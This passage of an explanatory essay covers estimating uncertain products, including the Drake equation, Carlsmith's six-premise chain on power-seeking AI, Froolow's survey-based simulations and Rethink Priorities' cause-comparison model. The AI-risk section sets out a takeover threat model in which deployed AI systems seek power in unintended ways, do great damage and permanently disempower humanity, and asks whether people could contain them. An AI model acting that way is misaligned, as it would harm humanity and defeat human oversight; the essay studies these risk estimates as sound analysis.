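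The same change left the probability that N is below one at 50%. So the enormous spread in fl is necessary for the claim about the observable universe but not for the one about the galaxy. Fodor's preferred model, with fl between 0.01 and 1 and several other factors changed, gives 6% for the galaxy and effectively zero for the universe.

One commenter replied that even this model removes the paradox, because its civilisations would be too far apart to notice one another. The distances support this for radio signals. The model's median is about 10,000 civilisations, and the formula in Prantzos for evenly spread civilisations puts neighbours about 1,400 light years apart. The 2018 paper cites an estimate that typical human radio emissions are detectable to about 59 light years. Another commenter pointed out that with so many civilisations in each galaxy, some early one should have had time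 to reach us, unless travel between galaxies is impossible.

A third reply defended the width of fl. To rule out tiny values, someone would need to show that a short molecule can copy itself, or that many different sequences would do, and nobody has. Asking what evidence would rule out the extreme values seems the right way to test a range. Fodor also argued against tiny values by citing a 2002 analysis by Lineweaver and Davis. From life's early start on Earth, they concluded with 95% confidence that life begins on at least 13% of similar planets. But they had started by assuming that every share from 0 to 100% was equally likely. That assumption gives shares below 0.1% only a 0.1% probability, so it almost ruled out rare life before they considered any evidence.

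According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), the 2018 model implicitly treats our own existence as uninformative about life elsewhere. Having seen one civilisation, the simplest estimate of the expected number in the observable universe is 1. Given that at least one exists, the probability that there are others is then 42%. The probability that we are alone is 58%, compared with 38% in the 2018 paper. Others reply that every civilisation finds life on its own planet however rare life is, so our existence may not be evidence of how rare it is. Philosophers have not agreed on an answer.

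Some astronomers thought the conclusion wasn't new, because they had long known that N might be close to zero. One remarked that the paper supports searching for aliens just as well, since very large values of N are also possible. Sandberg answered that published papers keep making confident statements about minimum probabilities for life. Both sides may be right, since specialists can take an idea for granted and still leave it out of their calculations.

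### The structure of the equation

Fodor also argued that the form of the equation favours small results, because four of the factors are fractions, which cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small. A new theory about how life could begin should make life seem more likely, but in this framework it may only add uncertainty and lengthen the low tail. Even a commenter who rejected most of Fodor's case accepted this point. It is more sensible to add the new route's contribution to the rate λ, which can only raise λ, than to widen the distribution.

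The number of factors also affects the result. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) notes that the choice of terms is debatable and that a longer list would also be reasonable. If a single factor, uniform between 0 and 2 in a billion, replaced the invented galaxy's nine, the mean would still be 100 stars with intelligent life, but the probability of an empty galaxy would fall from 21% to 0.5%. An estimator who splits one step into several and gives each its own wide range adds spread that may not reflect any extra ignorance.

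The equation may also omit routes to a civilisation. Centauri Dreams' *Mistakes in the Drake Equation* (2018) points out that one planet can produce more than one technological species. After a mass extinction like the one that ended the dinosaurs, land animals would recover in about 5 million years and a new intelligent species might take about 30 million, whereas a new biosphere needs 4 billion. Fodor adds that life could begin on moons or spread between planets. Including these routes raises N, but even a hundred successive civilisations per planet would add only two powers of ten, while the uncertainty in the origin of life spans 200. The added routes matter much more if fl is modelled as Fodor does.

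The calculation also assumes that the factors are independent. Häggström and Verendel had shown that correlations can affect conclusions about the Great Filter, and Sandberg discussed the problem in a blog post, *The Drake equation and correlations*. Independence is a reasonable first approximation because the factors describe different processes, but conditions that vary across the galaxy or over time could raise or lower several factors together. The 2018 paper tested two such cases, life spreading between planets and sterilising bursts of gamma rays, and found only modest effects.

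### What carries over to risk reduction

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted to know the probability that the product is close to zero, because an empty sky is surprising only if that probability is small. A funder usually wants the mean, and when the factors are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of their means. The seven means in the table above multiply to 28 million civilisations, which matches the simulated mean of 27 million to within sampling noise. Using those means as point estimates would therefore give the right expected number but would not show the 52% chance that N is below one.

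If each factor of the invented six-factor project is uniform between zero and twice its table value, the mean is still 8 microdooms, but the median is about 1.8 and the product has a 41% chance of being below 1. A funder who maximises expected risk reduction should still value the project at 8. Cutting the estimate because the product is probably small would count the low cases twice, since the mean already includes them.

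Multiplying the medians in the Drake table would have given about 2,000 civilisations, 14,000 times fewer than the product of the means. That is still far above 0.32, the median of the simulated product, because the distribution of fl is so skewed.

The mean of N and the probability that N is below one also depend on different parts of the ranges. If the longest possible lifetime of a civilisation were 1 billion years instead of 10 billion, the mean would drop from 28 million to about 3 million, while the probability that N is below one would only rise from 52% to 53%. Reducing the standard deviation of λ from 50 powers of ten to 5 has the opposite effect. The mean of fl stays at about a half, but the chance that fl is below 10^−10 falls from 42% to 2%. An estimator with limited time should therefore check the top of each range first when estimating an expected value, and the bottom first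 when finding out whether the product could be negligible. A later analysis applied the method to AI risk, mainly for the second purpose.

Astronomers who look for other civilisations and find none can update their estimate of the Drake equation's whole product. Risk reduction has no close equivalent. A funder can find out whether a research project succeeded and whether developers adopted its result, but if no catastrophe follows, nobody can observe whether the project prevented one.

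## What happened when the same method was applied to the risk of AI catastrophe?

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord could reuse an equation that astronomers had argued about for decades. AI risk has nothing as established, but Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a chain of six premises that other people soon began filling in with their own numbers. Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how likely it was that humanity would permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070. The premises are:

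1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy and persuasion.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do seek it but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion worth.
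5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise after the first has a probability conditional on the earlier ones, so the product is the probability that all six hold. Carlsmith put it at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% in May 2022. His low-end and high-end inputs gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%. The product can be small even if each premise seems more likely than not, since six probabilities of 61% multiply to about 5%.

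In an estimate of risk reduction, this whole product is a single factor, the size of the risk.

### A survey in place of the literature

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022) treated Carlsmith's chain like the Drake equation. Froolow, a health economist, wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund had published its own probabilities and offered prizes for arguments that would change them. Its central estimate was a 15% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI if someone builds AGI.

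Few people had published numbers for every step, so Froolow surveyed readers of three websites that often cover AI risk. Forty-two people answered, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. Froolow assumed that someone builds AGI, which removed Carlsmith's first premise, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people cause on purpose.

| Step, given all the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
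|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
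| **Product of the six** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **The same risk, asked for directly** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

Most of the difference between the two groups comes from the fifth step, which is about whether humans could contain a misbehaving system.

The averages in the table are geometric means of odds. Froolow changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, because a single 0% or 100% would otherwise have set the average to that value. An answer of 99.9% therefore counted as more certain than one of 100%. Froolow also faulted the survey because respondents understood "alignment" in different ways, could not give ranges, and did not all assume that no other catastrophe would happen first.

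### Five thousand synthetic estimates

Froolow then made 5,000 synthetic estimates, each combining one randomly chosen answer to each of the six questions. About half were below 3%, including about 38% that fell into the lowest category of risk. About 5% were at 50% or higher. The geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, and the simple mean was about 9.65%. Froolow concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that the AI risk community systematically overestimates the danger.

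The explanation was that high and low draws do not cancel out. If all six answers are 60%, the product is 4.7%. If one is 10%, another is 100% and the other four stay at 60%, the product is 1.3%. The low answer divides the product by six, but the high one can only multiply it by 1.67, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

Very low answers were rare in the survey, but the random draws put them in many of the synthetic estimates. Ten people gave at least one answer below 10%, for a total of 19 such answers out of a possible 252. Each synthetic estimate uses six randomly drawn answers, so at least 37% of the estimates should include one or more answers below 10%. If the other five answers are at their averages, a single answer of 10% lowers the estimate to about 3%.

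Froolow tested the simulation by varying Carlsmith's own estimates by at most 1%. This gave almost exactly Carlsmith's original result, so the low values came from the spread of the answers and not from a mistake in the simulation. Froolow also repeated the analysis with only the self-described experts' answers, and again with the estimates of Carlsmith and ten reviewers, adjusted to match the Future Fund's question. In both cases, 35% to 40% of the simulations gave a risk below 3%.

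A commenter suggested the harsher test of dropping the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question. Samotsvety's forecasters had similarly discarded their most extreme forecasts. When Froolow tried the test, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. So the headline figure depends on roughly the four lowest answers to each question, in a survey open to anyone who read the three websites.

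### Why the averages disagree

The same survey gives estimates of 18.7%, 9.65% and 1.6%, and a smaller example shows how one survey can produce such different figures. Suppose a chain has two steps, and for each step half the respondents say 99% and half say 10%.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average each step by geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 59% |
| Average each step by simple mean, then multiply | 30% |
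| Multiply random pairs of answers, then take the simple mean | 30% |
| Multiply random pairs of answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 22% |

The geometric mean of odds gives extra weight to answers near 0% or 100%. If two people answer 10% and 99% for a step, the geometric mean of odds gives 77%, while the simple mean is 54.5%, because an answer of 99% has odds of 99 to 1. After multiplication most results are small, and the smallest ones pull the average down. Froolow's 18.7% comes from averaging odds before multiplying, and the 1.6% comes from averaging them afterwards. When a commenter asked about the gap, Froolow agreed that the survey table changes method partway through and explained that earlier estimates had been calculated in the same way.

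Because the draws are independent, the simple mean is the same whether one multiplies or averages first. Froolow checked this at a commenter's request. The six simple means multiply to 9.74%, and Froolow attributed the small difference from the simulation's 9.65% to missing answers. The simulation also gives the shape of the distribution, including a median of about 3%.

This weakens the claim that people overestimate the risk because they ignore uncertainty. The median is so far below the mean because low draws outweigh high ones in a typical product, but the mean already includes those low draws. Someone who ignored uncertainty and multiplied the six simple means would have got the right expected value for these answers.

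### Is the risk 1.6% or 10%?

The sharpest objections were to the 1.6% figure. One commenter described a fair coin that decides which of two other coins to toss, one with a 99% chance of heads and one with a 1% chance. The probability of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of 99% and 1% is about 10%. The geometric mean for tails is also about 10%, so the two probabilities would not add up to 100%.

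Froolow had used the geometric mean of odds, though, which gives the correct 50% in this symmetrical case. The commenter accepted that and changed the example. Coin A is fair, coin B is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, and you win only if both land heads. Your chance of winning is then either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. Suppose a bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. At 25% it is worth $5 on average, but at 9% it appears to lose $11, so someone who used the geometric mean would wrongly turn it down.

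The rule behind the example is that the probability of an event is its probability in each possible world, weighted by how likely that world is:

P(catastrophe) = sum of P(world) × P(catastrophe in that world)

That is a simple mean, and another commenter used it to show that the essay's own figures rule out 1.6%. If there is a 5% chance that we live in a world where the risk is at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean.

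The comparison with the Drake equation also fails here. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord were estimating the probability of an empty galaxy, which is not linear in the expected number of civilisations, so the spread in their estimates changed the answer. The probability of catastrophe is linear in the risk, so if a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the overall risk is 18%.

Froolow and some commenters defended the geometric mean by replying that the survey answers are forecasts, and that pooling forecasts is a different problem from averaging over worlds. One commenter quoted a researcher who had found two large empirical comparisons in which the geometric mean of odds beat both the simple mean and the median. With this method, it also makes no difference whether forecasters update on the same news before or after pooling. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, and both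 then learn something that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming. Each forecaster's odds double, and so does the geometric mean of the odds, which raises the pooled forecast from 9.1% to 16.7%.

The simple mean lacks this property. It starts at 25.5%. Averaging the forecasters' updated estimates gives 34%, but updating the average itself gives 41%. The two results match if the forecaster who said 50% also gets more weight after the news, for having predicted it better. Reweighting is right for someone who thinks one of the two forecasters is correct but does not know which. The same researcher recommends the simple mean when the forecasts come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions.

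The pooling argument seems sound in general, but it gives the 1.6% little support. No respondent made any of the 5,000 synthetic forecasts. When the survey asked respondents directly for the whole risk, the geometric mean of odds of their forecasts was 23.2%. Froolow acknowledged that almost every participant put the risk above 1.6%. In a 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, the lowest of 44 answers was 1.9%. Froolow replied that nearly everyone who worked on the Drake equation had also been wrong before 2018. But the expected number of civilisations in the 2018 paper was still very high, at 27 million.

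A separate objection is that the method draws each answer independently, although someone who gives a high answer to one question may tend to give high answers to the others.

Froolow only weakly preferred the geometric mean, and withdrew a footnote suggesting that scoring rules for forecasts support it. The usual rule, the Brier score, measures squared error, which the arithmetic mean minimises. Froolow considered the distribution the main finding and any single number a poor summary of it.

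### What a funder should do

Suppose a project would remove 1% of the risk, in relative terms, if AGI arrives.

| How the funder reads the survey | Risk | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|---|
| Each synthetic estimate is a possible world, so take the simple mean | 9.65% | 965 |
| Each synthetic estimate is a forecast to pool, so take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 160 |
| Each respondent's direct answer is a forecast to pool, so take the geometric mean of odds | 23.2% | 2,320 |

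The choice between the first two rows changes the value of the project by a factor of six. A funder deciding whether to pay for it should use the simple mean if the simulations represent possible worlds, but if they represent forecasts, it is better to pool the direct answers. 1.6% is not the natural figure in either case. Froolow did not think using it would change most decisions, because plenty of work to reduce the risk would still be cost-effective at 1.6%.

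Froolow's advice to funders depends on the distribution. If the risk is either very low or very high, preparing for a middling risk suits neither case. If the risk is high, it might be worth giving up much of the economic benefit of AGI. If it is low, governments could treat AI roughly as they treat natural pandemics. It would therefore be useful to find out which world we are in. Froolow thought the most informative question was whether humans could contain an AI system that tried to take power.

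Froolow compared this to buying a house in an area where one careless electrician wired some of the houses. Those houses have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the rest have a 1% chance. A buyer who knows only that the average is 10% might buy expensive insurance, while one who knows about the electrician would find out who wired the house, then sell it if he did and skip the insurance if he didn't.

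The analogy works only if the simulations describe possible worlds, and a commenter doubted that they do. One respondent might think that survival depends on a fair coin toss in 2040. Another might think that alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Research into which world we live in would be useful only if the second respondent is right, but the survey would record 50% for both. If all 42 people had given identical answers, the synthetic estimates would have had no spread, however unsure each person was. The spread measures disagreement between people, so it is weak evidence that about half of possible worlds are safe.

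Some of the low-risk simulations do not represent safe worlds. In the survey's third step, respondents estimate the probability that nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task. Respondents who expect misuse give a low probability, which lowers the synthetic estimate. Froolow noted that an AI would still kill most people in such a scenario. A funder who cares about every kind of AI catastrophe should leave the third step out of the definition of a safe world.

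### Does the number of steps drive the answer?

Carlsmith could have used three steps or twelve. If people tend to give each step a middling probability, the total depends mostly on the number of steps. A commenter illustrated this by drawing six probabilities at random between 10% and 90%, to represent knowing almost nothing about any of them. Their product averages 1.6%. The average would be 12.5% with three steps and 50% with one.

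Froolow tested this by merging steps that might be redundant, which left a model with four steps. Very low estimates became somewhat less common, but the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. This check is weaker than it looks. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so if each merged step is just the product of the old answers, regrouping the steps doesn't change the average logarithm of the final estimates. The same is nearly true of odds when probabilities are small. The test cannot show what people would have said if the survey had asked them fewer questions.

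Comparing the six-step product with a direct question, which is in effect a one-step model, comes closer to showing how splitting the risk into steps affects the estimate. The direct question gave 23.2%, and the six-step product gave 18.7%. Among self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Splitting the risk into steps therefore lowered the estimate by about a fifth for the whole group and a quarter for the experts. These effects are modest, but respondents answered both kinds of question in one survey and may have adjusted their answers to match. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, but he already knew his earlier total.

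In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee, and gave him a 2% chance. Six stages at 50% each would give a similar figure, 1.6%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* uses the forecast as an example of a general mistake.

Yudkowsky's main complaint, which Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes, is that forecasters don't properly condition each stage on the earlier ones. Someone estimating the last stage has to imagine that Trump has already passed all the others, which would make him a much stronger candidate than he looked in 2015. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead pictured the later stages using his existing beliefs about Trump. Estimators could make the same mistake with Carlsmith's fifth premise, where they have to suppose that developers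 have already deployed systems that caused over a trillion dollars of damage, and then ask whether people would contain them.

People also avoid extreme probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that prediction markets in late March 2016 gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which implied roughly 80% for winning enough delegates and 90% for then getting through the convention. Without the market, 90% might have sounded overconfident. An estimator who never goes above 90% for any step would give a certain event a probability of at most 35% if it were split into ten steps, and at most 12% if it were split into twenty.

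None of this makes multiplying the factors wrong. Carlsmith replied to critics of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that not breaking a claim into parts can also mislead, because it hides how many things have to be true at once. The three-premise version was partly a response to this worry. His approach seems reasonable as long as estimators compare the product with a direct estimate, as Froolow's survey did.

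Multiplying the steps in a chain also understates the risk if catastrophe could happen without some of them. One commenter on Froolow's essay argued that people would build AGI out of curiosity even without strong incentives, and that someone would build a misaligned system even if alignment were easy. If so, Carlsmith's second and third premises should not be in the product. Removing the corresponding steps from Froolow's table and keeping the other answers the same raises the total from 18.7% to 26.4%. The increase is limited because respondents already thought both steps were likely.

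Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, made a more radical version of the argument, putting the probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He argued that ruin is the default and that avoiding it requires many things to go right. Developers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, their organisations have to handle AGI safely, and somebody needs a strategy for using it to prevent others from destroying the world.

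Carlsmith and Soares both multiply probabilities, but Carlsmith multiplies the steps to catastrophe and Soares multiplies the steps to survival. If catastrophe requires six things that each have a 60% chance, the risk is 4.7%. If survival requires six such things, the risk is 95.3%. In a simulation that draws the six probabilities at random from between 10% and 90%, the mean risk is 1.6% when the steps lead to catastrophe and 98.4% when they lead to survival. A commenter expected that applying Froolow's survey and simulation to a list like Soares's would have produced a far higher risk, and thought that result would have been just as misleading.

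Froolow answered that a model should multiply probabilities where an outcome requires several things together and add them where there are alternative ways to reach it. Froolow also argued that anyone who thinks Carlsmith's chain misdescribes the world should publish another model, with numbers. Soares did not give a probability for each of his steps, so nobody could run the same analysis on them.

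*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that adding up many routes to an outcome can produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high, when someone slightly overestimates each route. If there are 20 mutually exclusive routes to a disaster, each with a true probability of 0.1%, the total is 2%. An estimator who finds it hard to go below 2% for any route would get 40%.

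### Adding dates to the chain

In a sequel, entered in a later Open Philanthropy contest, Froolow kept Carlsmith's steps but changed the structure. A plain chain has no dates, so it cannot represent a race between a catastrophe and the research that would prevent it. The new model gave every event a time as well as a probability. It simulated thousands of races between an out-of-control AI catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe such as a pandemic, and a solution to alignment good enough to remove the risk completely, drawing the dates from the 2022 survey.

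Adding the dates lowered the risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%, a drop of about a third. In the survey, the median date was between 2054 and 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for solving alignment. With single best guesses, alignment is always solved slightly too late to help. But about 20% of respondents expected alignment to be solved first, and drawing dates at random includes those cases. Moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk.

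This model uses the mean probability for each step so that the change cannot be attributed to the sampling method. The starting figure is therefore 9.8%, close to the first essay's simple mean and six times its headline result.

The 6.7% depends on strong assumptions. The model treats alignment as a single event that cuts the risk to zero, and takes the date of that event from a small survey that did not clearly define alignment. Froolow said the new structure was not simply better than Carlsmith's, and offered it as evidence that structure deserves as much attention as the inputs. That conclusion holds up well, because changing the structure moved the result by a third even though every step's probability stayed the same.

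Other changes to the models' structure would raise the estimated risk. Both of Froolow's models assume that only one AGI matters, as Froolow acknowledged for the first, but containing one system doesn't guarantee containing the next. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a related concern, that Carlsmith's chain estimates the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe when it should estimate the chance that humanity reaches a state in which one is extremely unlikely. If each new generation of systems brought an independent 5% risk, the risk over ten generations would be about 40%, a much bigger change than the one Froolow found by adding dates.

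## Why can a few extreme cases decide the average?

Froolow's synthetic estimates had a median of about 3% and a mean of about 9.65%. The gap between them grows with the number of factors and the uncertainty about each. For lognormal factors, short formulas give its exact size.

### Multiplying lognormal factors

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, and the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve whatever the shape of each one's distribution. Products of many independent factors therefore tend towards a lognormal distribution. Monaco's *Statistical Distributions*, the manual of a simulation program, includes this standard result.

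Write a lognormal quantity as

X = m × e^(σZ)

Here Z is a random draw from the standard bell curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The log standard deviation σ (sigma) measures the spread. The median is m, because Z is below zero half the time.

To multiply independent lognormal factors, multiply their medians and add the squares of their sigmas:

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …

This works because the variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. Four equally uncertain factors together therefore have twice the sigma of one.

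The mean takes one more step. The bell curve has height φ(z) = e^(−z²/2) / √(2π), so each value z contributes m × e^(σz) × φ(z) to the mean. The exponents combine:

σz − z²/2 = σ²/2 − (z − σ)²/2

The contribution is therefore m × e^(σ²/2) × φ(z − σ). The last part is the same bell curve with its centre moved from 0 to σ. The area under it is still 1, so

mean = m × e^(σ²/2)

The share of the mean that comes from draws above z is the area under the shifted curve to the right of z. This area is Φ(σ − z), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. For any σ, half of the mean comes from draws above z = σ. The mean lies at z = σ/2, which is percentile Φ(σ/2).

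With a sigma of 1, the mean is at the 69th percentile, and the top 16% of draws account for half of its value. With a sigma of 3, the mean is at the 93rd percentile, and the top 0.13% of draws account for half.

### The six-factor project with medians

The invented research project from the first section has six factors that multiply to 8 microdooms, which is the expected value if the guesses are means. Suppose instead that the guesses are medians of lognormal distributions.

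A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the median on the logarithmic scale. If its top is R times its bottom, the standard deviation, sigma, is ln(R) / 3.29. An interval that spans a factor of 10, such as 3.2% to 32% around a median of 10%, has a sigma of 0.70. Multiplying six uncertain quantities with intervals this wide gives a combined sigma of √6 × 0.70 = 1.71.

| Span of each factor's 90% interval | Sigma of the product | Median | Mean | Percentile of the mean | 95th percentile | Share of the mean from the top 5% |
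|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 0.82 | 8 | 11 | 66th | 31 | 20% |
| Factor of 10 | 1.71 | 8 | 35 | 80th | 134 | 53% |
| Factor of 100 | 3.43 | 8 | 2,900 | 96th | 2,300 | 96% |

The medians, means and 95th percentiles are in microdooms. In the last row, the mean is above the 95th percentile, so someone who reported only a median and a 90% interval would give a range that excludes the expected value.

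If the guesses are means instead, the mean stays at 8 microdooms, but the median falls to 1.8 with tenfold intervals and 0.02 with hundredfold ones. In the experiments on best guesses, most people reported modes. If the guesses are modes, the mean is about 660 microdooms with tenfold intervals, or about 550 if no factor may exceed 100%. So with tenfold uncertainty, the meaning of "best guess" changes the expected value by a factor of about 70 to 80, which is more than most disagreements about a single input would change it.

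### Probabilities have a ceiling

The hundredfold row cannot be right as it stands. All six factors are probabilities or shares, which cannot exceed 100%, but a lognormal distribution has no upper limit. For a median of 20%, a hundredfold interval runs from 2% to 200%. At least one of the six factors is above 100% in about 43% of draws. About half of the mean of 2,900 microdooms comes from the 1 draw in 3,200 in which the project removes more than a million microdooms, which is impossible because a million microdooms is a 100% risk.

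The simplest fix is to replace every value above 100% with 100%, which cuts the mean from about 2,900 microdooms to about 355. With tenfold intervals, values seldom exceed 100%, so the same fix only cuts the mean from 35 to 33.

Capping probabilities at 100% leaves the estimator with odd beliefs, including a 5% chance that catastrophe is certain and a 12.5% chance that developers are certain to adopt the result. An alternative is to use a bell curve for the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the probability below 100% however large the odds are. If the interval for the odds spans a factor of 100, a factor with a median of 10% runs from 1.1% to 53%, and one with a median of 20% runs from 2.4% to 71%. The mean of the product is then about 77 microdooms.

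So the same six guesses, each with "hundredfold" uncertainty, give 2,900, 355 or 77 microdooms. The differences come entirely from the upper end of each range, which the estimator may never have thought about. The estimator can check this by working out the mean that each distribution implies for a single factor. The capped version turns a median of 10% into a mean of 21%, and the version with odds turns it into 16%. If the estimator would not bet on a catastrophe at either of those probabilities, then the 10% was already a mean, and the estimate returns to 8 microdooms.

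Ceilings also limit the argument that products tend towards a lognormal. The invented galaxy from the Drake reanalysis had nine factors, each uniform between 0 and 0.2, and a mean of 100 stars with intelligent life. The natural logarithm of a uniform factor has a standard deviation of 1, so the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 3. The product's geometric mean is about 6. A lognormal with the same geometric mean and spread would have a mean of about 570. It fits the middle of the distribution fairly well but overstates the mean, which depends on the upper tail. The lognormal has no upper limit, whereas each uniform factor cannot exceed 0.2.

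### Future population has no obvious ceiling

Estimates in microdooms cover only the probability of catastrophe. Comparing AI work with malaria nets also requires the number of future lives that a catastrophe would prevent, which nobody knows to within 30 orders of magnitude.

A commenter on Rethink Priorities' 2023 model used a range from 10^23 to 10^54 lives, with every power of ten equally likely. The lower end is meant for an extremely conservative reader. The upper end assumes that all the resources humanity could ever reach support digital people. The median is about 3 × 10^38 lives and the mean is 1.4 × 10^52. The top power of ten has about 3% of the probability and supplies 90% of the mean. The commenter added that the upper end could be 10^30 times higher if a civilisation waited for the universe to cool, because computation is more efficient at low temperatures. Using that higher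 figure would raise the mean by almost 30 powers of ten.

Another commenter thought that surviving the next few dangerous decades would be worth the equivalent of 10^70 happy lives. The first replied that, with today's population, a future that large requires an extinction risk of about 10^−60 per century, and that people who take the astronomical payoff seriously tend to ignore how improbable it might be. The response was that most of the expected value comes from worlds with extremely low long-term risk, even if they are unlikely.

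The disagreement is about whether probability falls faster than value rises. The first commenter illustrated it with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a value v falls in proportion to v^−α. With α = 1, the probability density at 10^70 is 10^40 times lower than at 10^50. This doesn't justify ignoring the larger value, because density is probability per unit of value, and the values around 10^70 cover a range 10^20 times as wide. The chance of landing within a given power of ten therefore falls only by a factor of 10^20, exactly as fast as the value rises. Every power of ten contributes the same amount to the mean, which is infinite. With α above 1, larger futures contribute less and less, and with α below 1 they contribute more and more.

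No data can determine which α applies to the size of the future. The commenter who proposed the Pareto distribution also noted that the main alternative depends on an arbitrary upper bound, and advised caution when priorities depend on such choices. A reader of *Making better estimates with scarce information* raised the same issue for smaller questions. Power laws have a much fatter tail than lognormals, and the right tail often largely determines the expected value.

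This problem does not arise when comparing two projects that reduce the same risk, because the size of the future multiplies both estimates and does not affect which is larger. The size of the future does matter when comparing causes, which is what Rethink Priorities built its model to do.

### An average that changed sign

Rethink Priorities built a program to compare work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk in a common unit: years of healthy life gained, or their equivalent, per $1,000 spent. Users supply a distribution for each input or accept the defaults. The program then draws 150,000 independent samples from every distribution and calculates a result for each set of draws.

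The default settings count only the next thousand years and assume that Earth's capacity limits the population. Users can move this cut-off as far into the future as they like. The model assumes that humanity, given enough time, will expand beyond the solar system at the same constant speed in every direction. The defaults for a small AI safety project assume that it lowers existential risk by between 1 and 55 microdooms, with a chance that it raises the risk instead.

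When the model included a long future, the average for existential risk work switched between positive and negative from one run of 150,000 samples to the next. It stabilized only after billions of samples. The inputs, code and project were the same each time, so a user who ran the model once could have concluded that the project was extremely valuable or extremely harmful.

The speed of expansion and the time until extinction mattered more than any other inputs, partly because the total depends on high powers of both. The volume that a civilisation has settled grows with the cube of both speed and time, so the total number of years lived over its history grows with the cube of its speed and the fourth power of its duration. Raising a lognormal quantity to a power multiplies its sigma by that power. If each input has only a tenfold interval, with a sigma of 0.70, the total has a sigma of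 √(3² + 4²) × 0.70 = 3.5. That is slightly more spread than the invented project gets from six factors with hundredfold intervals, and it makes the mean about 460 times the median.

Derek Shiller, who wrote the overview of the model, explained in the comments why the average changes sign between runs. When the draws are spread widely enough, the most extreme one determines the sign of the average. So if existential risk work backfires in a quarter of cases, about a quarter of runs should have a negative average.

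Another commenter guessed that a typical project has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction. In that case, a run of 150,000 samples contains an average of 1.5 in which the project has any effect, and 22% of runs contain none. The rest of the model, which calculates how many people would live and for how long, usually affects the answer through only one, two or three samples.

One user modeled a small biosecurity project with a future of 100 million years, expansion at 90% of the speed of light, and an extinction risk of 1 in 100 million per year, but never saw more than about 1,000 healthy years per $1,000. Rethink Priorities replied that the runs probably contained some prevented catastrophes but no prevented extinctions. Raising the probability of extinction produced very large numbers. Too few samples can therefore give a stable but wrong answer, which is less likely to arouse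 suspicion than one that keeps changing sign.

Rethink Priorities had expected extreme results in long-term estimates. It was more surprised that, even for less speculative projects, much of the expected value came from rare combinations of extreme inputs. Some results too extreme to fit on the model's charts accounted for a large share of the mean. Rethink Priorities concluded that the limits people set on their uncertainty can matter a great deal, and that working out what to believe about extreme values may be neglected.

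### Why simulation converges slowly

The error in a simulated average is typically about the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. For a lognormal quantity, the standard deviation is √(e^(σ²) − 1) times the mean, a multiple that grows very quickly with σ.

| Six-factor project | Standard deviation ÷ mean | Draws for an error of about 10% |
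|---|---|---|
| Tenfold intervals | 4.2 | 1,800 |
| Hundredfold intervals | 357 | 13 million |
| Hundredfold intervals, capped at 100% | 11 | 13,000 |

Simulations often use 10,000 draws, which is plenty for the first row but nearly useless for the second. The caps in the third row reduce the number of draws needed by a factor of about 1,000, because they remove the impossible draws that caused most of the spread.

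The errors are also lopsided. With uncapped hundredfold intervals, half of the mean comes from about 1 draw in 3,300. A run of 1,000 draws has a 74% chance of containing none of those draws, and its average is then half the true value or less. Occasionally a run contains an enormous draw, and its average is far too high. Estimating the error from the run itself doesn't help much, because a run without extreme draws also shows too little spread. Repeating the whole simulation with new random numbers is a better test, and it reveals the changes of sign in the 2023 model.

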